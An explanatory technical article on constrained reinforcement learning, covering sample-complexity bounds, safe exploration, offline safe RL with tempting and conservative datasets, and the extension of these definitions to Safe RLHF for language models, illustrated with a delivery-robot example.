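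The strict online formula is H²/ζ² times the relaxed one. If an episode has H = 100 steps and the safest policy stays ζ = 10 below the limit, the strict guarantee requires about 100 times as many episodes. For 100 states, 4 actions and ε = 1, that means roughly 40 billion episodes instead of 400 million. With a margin of 50 the factor is only 4, and with a margin of 1 it is 10,000. These figures are for the hardest problems of each size, so a particular robot may need far fewer episodes.

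No algorithm can improve much on these rates in the worst case. The relaxed online rate matches the known lower bound for unconstrained problems, so a cost limit barely slows learning if small violations are acceptable. The strict rate matches a lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues proved for learning with a simulator. This bound also applies online, because a simulator can generate whole episodes, so any online method that beat the bound could be run on a simulator and beat it there too.

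Liu, Li and Yang convert the simulator bound by replacing 1/(1−γ) with H, but their main text leaves out part of the argument. The original bound counts single transitions, and each episode contains H of them, so a direct conversion gives only SAH⁴/(ε²ζ²) episodes. The missing factor of H presumably arises because the transition probabilities in their setting can differ at each step, so the agent has H times as many to learn.

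### Aiming below the limit

Both strict results rely on a safety margin, Δ. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from its trials, then solves the estimated problem with a limit of κ − Δ instead of κ. The learned policy is feasible if Δ covers both the error in its estimated cost and the inaccuracy of the solution. Vaswani and colleagues reserve a fifth of Δ for the inaccuracy of the solution. If the robot in the second town aims for a cost return of 3 instead of 4, the solution can overshoot by 0.2 and the estimate can be 0.8 too low without the true cost return exceeding 4.

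This margin of 1 lowers the best reward return from 7 to 6.5 because the robot can take the shortcut on only one trip in eight instead of one in four.

A learner in an unfamiliar problem doesn't know the curve of best reward against the limit, so it can't read the price off like this. Liu, Li and Yang bound the price by mixing the optimal policy with the safest one. If the safest policy gets a weight of Δ/ζ, the mixture's cost return is at most

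(1 − Δ/ζ)κ + (Δ/ζ)(κ − ζ) = κ − Δ

The mixture meets the lower limit and gives up at most a fraction Δ/ζ of the optimal reward return. That return is at most H, so lowering the limit by Δ reduces the optimal return by at most ΔH/ζ. For the robot, ζ is 4, so the mixture takes the slow road on a quarter of trips and earns 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 2 = 5.75. The actual loss is smaller than this bound suggests, because replacing short-cut trips with main-road trips sacrifices less reward than sending the robot down the slow road.

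The same calculation shows why the Slater margin affects how much data is needed. To lose at most ε/2 in reward, the algorithm has to set Δ = ζε/(2H). With H = 100, ζ = 10 and ε = 1, Δ is 0.05, so the learner must estimate cost returns to within about 0.05. A relaxed guarantee allows errors of about 0.5. Statistical errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so ten times the precision takes 100 times the data.

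Vaswani and colleagues show that this precision is necessary in the worst case. A slightly larger error can make the optimal policy look infeasible, and the learner then has to use one that earns noticeably less. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) finds the same dependence on 1/(ε²ζ²) for agents judged on their long-run average, and also tightens the constraint to get a strict guarantee.

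The margin depends on ζ, which a designer may not know. Vaswani and colleagues can estimate ζ to within a factor of 2 with about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) extra samples. With several limits, *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) defines ζ as the most room any policy can leave in its tightest constraint. If the robot also has a battery limit of 2.5 units and the slow road uses 1 unit, ζ falls from 4 to 1.5. A bound proportional to 1/ζ² then requires about seven times as much data.

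The policy that Liu, Li and Yang call strictly feasible is a mixture of all the policies the agent used during training, so a designer who keeps only the last policy loses the guarantee. But the expected cost, averaged over the whole training run, is at most κ per episode.

### Staying within the limit while learning

An agent that knows nothing about its environment can't avoid violations entirely. As Müller and colleagues explain, it can't know that an action is unsafe before trying it at least once.

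*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that zero violation is possible, with high probability, if the agent starts with a policy it knows to be strictly within the cost limit. In each episode, the algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated rewards, which encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions. It also adds an allowance for uncertainty to the estimated costs, and considers only policies that stay within the limit with that allowance included.

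At the start, the allowance may be so large that no policy passes this test, not even the safe one. The agent therefore repeats the safe policy until that policy's estimated cost, including the allowance, falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit. For a robot that knows the slow road is safe, the true cost is 0 and the limit is 4, so the midpoint is (0 + 4)/2 = 2.

The robot can then explore by taking an unknown road with small probability. If it is sure that the slow road has no close passes and that no road has more than 40, it can take an unknown road on one delivery in ten, because the expected number of close passes is then at most 0.1 × 40 = 4. Once it has learned from its trials that this road has at most 16 close passes, it can go there on one delivery in four. Every policy along the way is feasible, but the guarantee covers expected cost, so a single exploratory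 trip could still pass close to 40 people.

Safe exploration slows learning. The bound on lost reward is larger than for similar algorithms that allow violations by a factor of H/(κ − c⁰), where c⁰ is the cost return of the known safe policy. With H = 100 and a margin κ − c⁰ of 10, this factor is 10. The bound on the average loss per episode is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so bringing it down to the same level takes 100 times as many episodes. This is the same factor as for strict feasibility, although here it comes from comparing upper bounds, which may not be tight. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, who studied the same requirement in 2025, say it is an open question whether an algorithm can avoid the dependence on the margin.

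*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* extends the guarantee of zero violation to problems with too many states to list, provided that rewards, costs and transitions have a linear structure. Its algorithm uses the known safe policy only while its estimate of that policy's cost is uncertain. In a simplified version with one decision per episode, the number of episodes that use the safe policy grows only logarithmically with the total number of episodes.

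Liu, Zhou and colleagues can keep the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts, if the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost. The agent doesn't need to know which policy it is. Ignoring numerical factors and logarithms, the constant is H⁵S³A/(κ − c⁰)², or 4 × 10¹⁴ for the problem with 100 states and 4 actions. An episode can exceed the limit by at most 100, so the bound gives no information for the first few trillion episodes. Safe episodes also offset unsafe ones in the total.

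*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) considers limits on the cost of each step. It similarly allows violations during exploration and bounds their total, but doesn't let low-cost steps offset high-cost ones. It assumes only that a safe policy exists.

### When the cost limit is uncertain

All these methods assume that the agent knows the limit. In *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, Zuo and He (2025) consider agents that have to infer it, such as a car on unfamiliar roads in bad weather. Their agent receives noisy readings of the limit as it acts and averages the more recent ones to get an estimate and a range around it.

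For a cost limit, the low end of this range is the pessimistic limit and the high end is the optimistic one. (Zuo and He write their constraints as minimum requirements, so their pessimistic threshold is the higher one.) The pessimistic feasible set contains the policies that satisfy the pessimistic limit, and the optimistic feasible set contains those that satisfy the optimistic limit. With high probability, the true feasible set includes every policy in the pessimistic set and no policy outside the optimistic set.

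If the delivery robot's readings put the limit between 3 and 5 and the true limit is 4, the two choices lead to different errors:

| Limit the robot uses | Reward return | Cost return | Status under the true limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (pessimistic) | 6.5 | 3 | Feasible, conservative |
| 5 (optimistic) | 7.5 | 5 | Infeasible, tempting |

A designer can also choose a limit between the two ends. Zuo and He suggest a weighted average of them, but their theorems cover only the ends. For both ends, they prove that lost reward and total violation grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

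Even the pessimistic version doesn't guarantee zero violation. It uses a pessimistic estimate of the limit but an optimistic estimate of how well a policy meets the constraint, and its violation measure allows violations to be cancelled out. Zuo and He conclude that pessimistic limits reduce violations but also lower reward. The robot example supports this, but their bounds support it only partly, because with a single constraint, the terms that come from the unknown limit are of the same order in both versions' violation bounds.

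Pessimism also has a practical drawback early on, when the pessimistic feasible set may be empty. The range starts as wide as the whole scale of possible costs, so the pessimistic limit may be zero or lower.

### Computing a feasible policy

Even an agent that knows all the probabilities has to compute its policy. When the limits are on expected cost and the policy may be randomised, this is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. Deterministic policies are harder to compute. According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025), finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard with a single constraint, and with two constraints so is finding any feasible one.

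The problem is hard when the robot can't randomise. Suppose three customers offer a robot jobs with rewards of 7, 4 and 4 and costs of 3, 2 and 2, and its limit is 4. A robot that can randomise accepts the first job, which has the most reward per unit of cost, and tosses a coin for the second, for an average reward of 9 and an average cost of 4. A robot that must answer yes or no does best to refuse the first job and accept the other two, for a reward of 8. It can't just accept jobs in order of reward per unit of cost, and with 50 jobs there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

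With one constraint, a feasible deterministic policy is still easy to find by minimising the cost alone. This method no longer works with two constraints. Suppose every parcel must go by canal or by street, and each route may carry at most half the total weight. A deterministic robot then has to divide the parcels into two groups of equal weight, which is also NP-hard. A robot that tosses a coin for each parcel meets both limits on average without any calculation.

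Allowing randomised policies makes the problem easy only when the constraints limit expected cost. For the other common types of constraint, such as chance constraints, the problem remains NP-hard even then.

McMahan shows that a computer can nevertheless find a good approximation in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a fixed number of constraints, the algorithm returns a policy that earns at least as much as the best feasible one and exceeds each limit by at most ε. It divides the remaining limit among the possible next states, as Chow and Pavone do, and rounds the amounts so that there are few enough to check. It handles expected-cost limits, chance constraints, limits on every episode, and combinations of these. With continuous states, the policy may also fall short of the best reward by ε. No polynomial-time algorithm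 can remove the ε unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

This guarantee is relaxed, so the resulting policy can be tempting. With ε = 1, the robot may accept the first two jobs, earning 11 at a cost of 5.

Aiming ε below the limit would restore feasibility, but it can greatly reduce the reward of a deterministic policy. In the second town with a limit of 2, a robot that must keep to one road takes the main road and earns 6. If it aims for 1.9, it must take the slow road and earns only 2. A robot that can mix the two roads would lose just 0.2 with the same margin.

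### When no policy is feasible

Sometimes the limit is too low for any policy to meet, as when roadworks close the slow road and the main road's cost of 2 exceeds a limit of 1. Many learning algorithms don't report this. A Lagrangian method raises its multiplier in every round, because every policy exceeds the limit. Once the multiplier passes 0.5, the robot always takes the main road, which is the safest one left. But to learn that the limit is impossible, the operator would have to notice that the multiplier keeps rising.

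McMahan's algorithm either returns an approximate policy or correctly reports that no policy is feasible. A returned policy does not prove that a feasible one exists, because it may exceed the limit by a permitted amount. With ε = 1, the main road is within that permitted excess, so the algorithm may return it even though it breaks the limit of 1.

If the limit is exactly 2, the main road is feasible but ζ is 0, and a learner that has to estimate costs can't establish from any finite number of trips that the road's cost is 2 and not 2.001. A strict guarantee is therefore impossible, but a relaxed one is still possible because the number of episodes it needs doesn't depend on ζ.

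The best remedy is to give the agent a safe way to decline the task. If the robot can stay at the depot, with no reward and no cost, a feasible policy exists for every nonnegative limit. With a limit of 1, the robot would make half its deliveries by the main road and refuse the rest, for a reward return of 3. Avoiding all violations during learning also requires a known safe policy, and staying at the depot provides one.

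An aircraft in flight has no such option. Its designer can choose the policy with the lowest cost, or raise the limit openly and solve the new problem. Raising the limit only to the lowest achievable cost leaves no Slater margin. If the robot can't refuse deliveries, a limit of 3 would give it a margin of 1 and a best reward return of 6.5. If several limits conflict, someone also has to decide which to raise, because the constrained problem includes no ranking of the harms.

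## What changes when the agent learns only from recorded data?

An agent that learns by trial and error may break the limit many times before it finds a feasible policy. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by training the agent on a fixed dataset of recorded episodes, also called trajectories. The agent doesn't act until training is over, so the training itself harms nobody. But the agent can't test its conclusions, and what it learns depends heavily on the behaviour policy, the policy of whoever collected the data.

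### Why offline methods stay close to the data

*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of how an agent can misjudge an action missing from its data. The agent can choose among three actions with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and costs of 0, 0 and 10, but the data contain only the first two. The recorded reward rises from the first action to the second while the cost stays at zero, so the agent may conclude that the third action is safe and has the highest reward. A deterministic policy would then always take it, at a cost of 10. A policy that chooses actions in proportion to their rewards would take it half the time, at an average cost of 5. An agent that learned by trial and error would discover the mistake the first time it tried the third action.

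Most offline methods therefore penalise policies that depart from the behaviour policy π_B. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, write the general form as a Lagrangian with one extra term. In the notation used so far, the agent maximises

V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − κ) − w·D(π, π_B)

where D measures how much the two policies differ and w sets the strength of the penalty.

Staying close to the data can keep the agent from meeting its cost limit or from earning much reward. Suppose the robot in the second town, with its limit of 4, learns from another robot's records. It may use only the recorded roads, and its designer lets it reroute at most 20% of all trips. If the other robot took the short cut 90% of the time and the main road otherwise, its cost return was 9.2. Rerouting 20% of trips to the main road lowers this to 7.6, so the learner can't meet the limit. If the other robot instead took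 the slow road 80% of the time and the main road otherwise, the learner can raise the main road's share to 40%. Its cost return is then 0.8, but its reward return is 3.6, far below the optimal 7.

A penalty is more flexible than a fixed cap on rerouted trips. As long as the records include a safer road, the multiplier λ can in principle rise until the robot complies. But this requires good cost estimates, which are hard to get from somebody else's behaviour. An error that shifts all reward estimates equally is harmless, because the robot only compares them with one another. The same error in the cost estimate matters, because the robot compares that estimate with a fixed limit, κ. If the estimate is always 1 too low, λ stops rising when the true cost is still 5, which is 1 above the limit.

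### Tempting and conservative datasets

Yao and colleagues call this problem safe dataset mismatch and describe it in terms of tempting and conservative policies. Conservative policies have lower reward and lower cost than the optimal policy. They call a dataset tempting or conservative according to the policy that collected it. An agent that stays close to a tempting dataset tends to exceed the cost limit, while one that stays close to a conservative dataset tends to get too little reward.

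In the robot example, records in which 90% of trips take the short cut are tempting, and those in which 80% take the slow road are conservative. Some datasets are neither. For example, a robot that splits its trips equally between the two routes breaks the limit but earns no more than the optimum.

Mixing tempting and conservative datasets can also cancel their faults. A robot that always takes the short cut produces tempting records, and one that always takes the main road produces conservative records. If a quarter of the combined records come from the first robot and the rest from the second, an agent that copies them follows the optimal policy.

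Yao and colleagues support their account with a bound. If d_D and d* are the distributions of states in the data and under the optimal policy, the cost returns of the learned and optimal policies differ by at most

2C_m/(1−γ) × [TV(d_D, d*) + average TV(π, π*)]

where TV is total variation distance and the average is over the states that the optimal policy visits. With γ = 0.99 and a largest single-step cost of 1, a total mismatch of 0.1 allows a difference of 20. The proof assumes that the learned policy's state distribution lies between those of the data and the optimal policy. This can fail when a small mistake takes the agent into states that neither contains, which is one of the main risks of offline learning.

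In experiments, researchers create tempting datasets by deleting records. They usually start with the data from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for which Liu, Guo and colleagues collected over 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. The team trained policies under many cost limits so that the data would cover a wide range of rewards and costs. Their software can remove trajectories from any chosen part of that range to imitate data collectors who were too cautious or too reckless.

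To create tempting datasets, *FAWAC* follows Yao and colleagues in setting the cost limit at 20 and randomly deleting 90% of the trajectories with a cost of 30 or less. This makes safe examples scarce, but it doesn't establish that the data are tempting in the defined sense. That depends on whether the behaviour policy earns more reward than the optimal policy, and nobody knows the optimal policy's return for these tasks.

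### Reward frontiers and ε-reducible datasets

A year earlier, the constrained decision transformer paper had proposed a measure that needs no optimal policy. It uses only the total reward R(τ) and total cost C(τ) of each recorded trajectory τ:

Pareto frontier: PF(κ) = the highest R(τ) with C(τ) ≤ κ

Inverse Pareto frontier: IPF(κ) = the highest R(τ) with C(τ) ≥ κ

Reward frontier: RF(κ) = the highest R(τ) with C(τ) = κ

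A dataset is ε-reducible at the limit κ if PF(κ) = IPF(κ) + ε. A negative ε means that the most rewarding trajectories in the data break the limit.

Suppose the robot has records of six deliveries, whose rewards and costs vary from trip to trip.

| Delivery | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow road | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Main road | 6 | 2 |
| 3. Main road | 5 | 3 |
| 4. Short cut | 9 | 8 |
| 5. Short cut | 11 | 12 |
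| 6. Short cut, with a breakdown | 4 | 9 |

With a cost limit of 4, the best reward is 6 within the limit and 11 at or above it, so ε = 6 − 11 = −5. The reward frontier is defined only at the six recorded costs and falls from 6 at a cost of 2 to 5 at a cost of 3. Such dips are common in small samples.

If the designer deletes deliveries 4 and 5, the best reward above the limit is 4 and ε rises to 2. A robot that copies the most rewarding trip on record now takes the main road and respects the limit, even if it ignores cost. The name "reducible" refers to how the problem gets closer to ordinary offline learning as ε grows. If the designer also deleted delivery 6, no recorded trip would reach the limit, so ε would be undefined even though this is the easiest case.

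*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that a smaller ε makes a task harder, and tests this with three offline learners that ignore cost. On each of two tasks, each learner trained once on the full dataset and once on the dataset without the high-reward trajectories that exceeded the cost limit. The table gives the learners' costs as multiples of the limit, and ε as a fraction of the highest recorded reward.

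| Learner | Ant-Run, full (ε = −0.04) | Ant-Run, reduced (ε = 0.19) | Drone-Run, full (ε = −0.28) | Drone-Run, reduced (ε = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 2.47 | 0.91 | 4.69 | 1.03 |
| BCQ | 5.39 | 1.19 | 3.01 | 0.51 |
| BEAR | 1.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

Every cost fell, and four of the six reduced-data policies stayed within the limit, compared with one of the six trained on full data. This fits the conjecture but doesn't isolate the effect of ε, because the reduced datasets also contain less dangerous driving. A better test would compare them with datasets that had the same number of high-cost, low-reward trajectories removed instead. The paper also warns against comparing ε across tasks.

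### Lucky episodes

The paper compares ε-reducibility with temptation and calls the two perspectives complementary. They can give different results because temptation concerns the expected returns of policies, while ε concerns the totals of single trajectories.

Deleting deliveries 4 and 5 from the record makes ε positive, but it doesn't change the town, so the problem is still tempting at a limit of 4. Conversely, at a limit of 10 the problem isn't tempting, but with all six deliveries on record, the best reward within the limit is 9 and the best above it is 11, so ε is −2.

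Luck can make ε badly misleading. Suppose the robot once took the short cut on a public holiday, when the street was empty, and earned 12 at a cost of 1. With a limit of 4, adding this delivery to the original six raises ε from −5 to 1. The data now suggest that the robot can safely maximise reward, but it would do so by copying the short cut, where it should expect 10 close passes. The paper acknowledges that in a highly random environment, a dataset is likely to contain trajectories with high reward and low cost that are due only to "lucky" starting conditions.

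The paper's own learning method, the constrained decision transformer, trains a neural network to predict each recorded action from recent states and actions, the reward still to come and the cost still to come. The designer enters the desired reward and cost after training, so the cost limit can change without retraining. Some requests are impossible, such as a reward of 11 at a cost of 4 when no recorded delivery achieved this. During training, the method therefore pairs sampled impossible requests with the recorded trajectory that has the highest reward within the requested cost. For this example and the original six deliveries, that is delivery 2. On five robot tasks, the average cost was 0.72 times the limit with this step and 1.54 times without it.

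However, these requests lead to the short cut if the data include a lucky trip. To test this, the experimenters relabelled between 0.1% and 2% of the high-cost trajectories on Drone-Run as low-cost. A defence that spreads the requests over several neighbouring trajectories kept the cost below the limit in every test. Another defence, which deletes trajectories from sparsely filled parts of the reward-cost plane, had a cost of 1.32 times the limit with 2% false labels. This second defence could be especially risky on tempting data, because genuinely safe trajectories are also rare there and it might delete them.

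The benchmark by Liu and colleagues includes a similar stress test. A filter relabels the costs of some high-cost trajectories as low and raises their rewards, so that researchers can check whether these trajectories mislead an algorithm.

### Reshaping the data

One remedy for mismatch is to reweight the data before training. Suppose the robot has 90 records of the short cut and 10 of the main road. If each main-road trip gets 27 times the weight of a short-cut trip, the weighted data contain three main-road trips for every short-cut trip, and a robot that copies those proportions follows the optimal policy.

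Yao and colleagues tried reweighting whole trajectories by their reward and cost. This worked when the data covered all kinds of behaviour, but not on a tempting dataset that lacked the necessary trajectories. Their printed formula for the weights probably contains a sign error, because it gives more weight to trajectories whose costs are further from the limit, even when those costs are far too high.

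Reweighting can't combine parts of different trips. Suppose a robot drives carefully before a bridge and recklessly after it in one recorded trip, and does the reverse in another. Neither trip is safe, but a trip made of the two careful halves would be. OASIS, the method of Yao and colleagues, generates such combinations with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps.

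During training, the model sees short sequences of recorded states, each labelled with its total reward and cost. A quarter of the time the labels are hidden, so the model learns to make two estimates of the noise: n₀ without labels and n_y with labels y. To generate a new sequence, it starts from a recorded state followed by pure noise, and at each step removes

n₀ + g(n_y − n₀)

where y is now the desired reward and cost, and g sets how strongly they steer the result. The designer chooses the desired cost from the limit and the desired reward from the range in the data. A second network infers which action leads from each state to the next, and others predict the reward and cost of each step. An ordinary offline algorithm then learns from the generated data.

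For this last step, Yao and colleagues used BCQ-Lagrangian, which combines BCQ with a multiplier. Comparing its results on the original and reshaped data therefore shows how much the reshaping contributed. The table covers six tempting datasets, with costs as multiples of the limit and rewards as fractions of the highest reward in the data.

| Task | Original data: reward | Original data: cost | Reshaped data: reward | Reshaped data: cost |
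|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Run | 0.51 | 1.96 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| Car-Run | 0.96 | 2.31 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 0.76 | 5.19 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Ball-Circle | 0.76 | 2.62 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Car-Circle | 0.79 | 3.25 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.88 | 3.90 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The algorithm broke every limit when trained on the original data but respected them all when trained on the reshaped data. None of the eight other methods stayed within every limit. The constrained decision transformer exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. A simpler generator, which produced nearly the same data whatever reward and cost the designer requested, also led to violations on five. Synthetic data therefore don't help much unless they match the requested reward and cost.

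The loss in reward varies greatly by task. On Car-Circle it is almost nothing, but on Drone-Run the robot loses over 80% of its reward. On Car-Run, three other methods were safe and earned more reward than Yao and colleagues' method, including the constrained decision transformer with 0.96, although Yao and colleagues claim that only their method learned policies that were both safe and rewarding. Some of the costs are also uncertain because each task had only three training runs. On Car-Circle, the average cost is 0.89 with a standard deviation of 0.59.

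On Ball-Circle, the method still worked when the generated dataset was less than 2% the size of the original. Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can exceed the limit. One of its terms doesn't shrink as the networks become more accurate, so the bound doesn't show that better training would eliminate violations. They acknowledge that avoiding all violations remains difficult when the data are poor.

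### Lowering cost without a reward term

In December 2024, *FAWAC* proposed a simpler treatment of tempting data. Its general method copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those that lead to high reward and low cost. It assumes that the limit is achievable from every recorded state, which is unrealistic for tempting data if the policy has to stay close to them. The variant for tempting datasets, FAWAC-T, assumes the opposite and leaves reward out. It gives each recorded action the weight

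exp(−A_c(s,a)/T)

where A_c is the extra future cost of the action, compared with the policy's average in that state, and T controls how strongly the method favours cheap actions.

The paper justifies leaving out the reward by assuming that the behaviour policy already earns at least as much as the optimal policy. This holds for the robot whose records are 90% short cut and 10% main road, because its behaviour policy earns 9.6 and the optimal policy earns 7. With T = 2, the value in the paper's experiments, the learned policy takes the main road 86% of the time. It earns 6.57 at a cost of 3.13, which is a good result.

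But the assumption doesn't guarantee a good result. Suppose half of the main-road records are slow-road trips instead. The behaviour policy still earns 9.4, well above the optimum. The slow road has the lowest cost, so the method now chooses it 67% of the time, and the reward return falls to 3.6. High reward in the data doesn't help if the agent moves towards the safest recorded actions regardless of their reward.

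The experiments also cast doubt on the assumption itself. Behaviour cloning, which copies the actions in the data without using reward or cost, gives a rough estimate of the behaviour policy's reward. The reward of any safe policy is a rough lower bound on the optimal policy's reward.

| Task | Behaviour cloning: reward | OASIS: reward | FAWAC-T: reward | FAWAC-T: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Run | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
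| Car-Run | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Drone-Run | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Ball-Circle | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Car-Circle | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.79 |

On Car-Circle, the safe OASIS policy earns 0.76 and the policy cloned from the data earns 0.59, so the optimal policy probably earns more than the behaviour policy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a cloned policy can perform worse than the one it copies. If the optimal policy does earn more, the assumption is false on this task, and the dataset isn't tempting by Yao and colleagues' definition. FAWAC-T also falls furthest behind OASIS on this task. On the other tasks, the cloned policy earns more than both safe policies, except on Car-Run, where it earns about as much as the better one.

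FAWAC-T stays within all six limits, and its average reward of 0.56 is almost the same as the 0.55 of OASIS. The differences on individual tasks are large. OASIS earns more on four tasks, and FAWAC-T earns far more on Drone-Run. The comparison of rewards is only approximate, because the two papers define normalised reward differently yet report identical figures for several methods. FAWAC-T has the practical advantage of needing no generated data.

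### Sorting whole trajectories

Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, avoid estimating future costs altogether. They label the most rewarding safe trajectories as desirable, and the least rewarding safe ones and all unsafe ones as undesirable. They then train the policy π as a classifier that should give desirable trajectories a high score:

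score(τ) = α × the sum over all steps t of γ^t × log(π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t))

Here π_ref is a policy that copies the behaviour in the whole dataset, and α is a constant. A trajectory scores highly if the new policy is more likely than π_ref to take its actions, so training the classifier makes desirable behaviour more likely and undesirable behaviour less likely.

Gong and colleagues tested trajectory classification on the 38 benchmark tasks. Its average cost was below the limit in each of the three simulators, at 0.92, 0.52 and 0.55 times the limit. The only other method that stayed below the limit in all three was behaviour cloning on safe trajectories alone, which got less reward in each. In the driving simulator, for example, its reward was 0.18, compared with 0.53 for trajectory classification.

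Classifying whole trajectories applies the limit to every episode rather than to the average. If every short-cut trip has 10 close passes, the classifier favours always taking the main road. The labels also depend on luck. The short-cut trip on the public holiday would be labelled desirable, and it would get the highest weight because it earned the most.

The main comparison uses the benchmark's standard datasets, so it doesn't show how the method performs on tempting ones. Deleting 90% of the low-cost trajectories at random would leave about a tenth of the desirable examples. In one experiment, Gong and colleagues removed all the desirable examples and trained only on undesirable ones. The resulting policies typically earned very little reward, and some had very high costs, because the data included no examples of what to do instead of the undesirable behavior.

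## Do the definitions carry over to training language models?

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a neural network called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. This single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful and a refusal is less harmful.

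*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) scores harm separately from helpfulness and sets a limit on the harm score, which makes training a constrained Markov decision process. The definitions of feasibility, optimality and temptation carry over, but need some care because the objective includes an extra penalty and both scores are only estimates.

### How Safe RLHF sets up the problem

The policy is the language model. An episode starts with a user's prompt x, each action adds a token (a word or part of a word), and the episode ends when the answer y is complete. The answer then receives a reward R(x,y) for helpfulness and a cost C(x,y) for harm. The aim is to

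maximise E[R(x,y)], subject to E[C(x,y)] ≤ κ

where both averages run over prompts and answers.

The reward model learns from comparisons between answers. If two answers have rewards R₁ and R₂, it predicts that people prefer the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(R₂−R₁)). The cost model learns in the same way from comparisons of which answer is more harmful, and also from labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe across 14 categories of harm. These labels train it to give unsafe answers a cost above zero and safe answers a cost below zero.

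Dai and colleagues first set the goal that every answer should have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer is safe, so they limit the average cost instead. They enforce this limit during training with a Lagrange multiplier.

They applied the method to Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in three rounds. In each round they collected new answers, paid crowdworkers to compare them, and trained new reward and cost models. The cost limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses.

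The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to the crowdworkers. The model's Elo score, a rating based on human judges' head-to-head comparisons, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. For comparison, the team trained models with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Models trained with the extreme weights did better on one goal at the expense of the other, and those trained with the moderate weights of 1 and 2 improved less than the model trained with the adjustable multiplier.

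### Which language models are tempting?

A tempting language model gets a higher helpfulness score than the best feasible one and exceeds the harm limit. A conservative one is less helpful and less harmful than the best feasible one, for instance because it refuses too many harmless requests. The papers on language models covered here don't use the concept of temptation, so this mapping is an inference from the definitions.

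*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports results that we can classify this way. It compares Safe RLHF with SACPO, which learns from preferences without a separate reinforcement learning stage, and with RePO, the paper's own method, which penalises each harmful answer separately. The cost limit is 0.

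| Starting model | Method | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
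| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The original Alpaca-7B is infeasible but, judged by reward alone, not tempting, because the RePO model gets a higher reward and stays within the limit. The SACPO version of Llama3.2-3B may be tempting. It exceeds the limit and gets a reward 2.74 higher than the better of the two feasible models, but the highest reward a feasible model could get is unknown.

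### The penalty for moving away from a reference model

RLHF normally includes a penalty that keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the answers that the new model gives. With a penalty weight β, the objective becomes

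J(π) = V_r(π) − β·KL(π, π_ref)

The optimal policy is now the feasible policy with the highest J, which may not be the one with the highest reward. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with the same scores as the robot's roads in the second town: a refusal (reward 2, cost 0), a cautious answer (reward 6, cost 2) and a detailed, dangerous answer (reward 10, cost 10). The cost limit is 4. Without a reference model, the best policy again uses a 75/25 mixture, giving the cautious answer 75% of the time and the dangerous one 25% of the time, for an average reward of 7.

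If the reference model gives each answer a third of the time and β is 2, the best feasible policy refuses 15% of the time, gives the cautious answer 56% of the time and gives the dangerous one 29% of the time. Its cost is still 4 and its reward is only 6.55, but its J is 6.29, compared with 5.93 for the 75/25 mixture.

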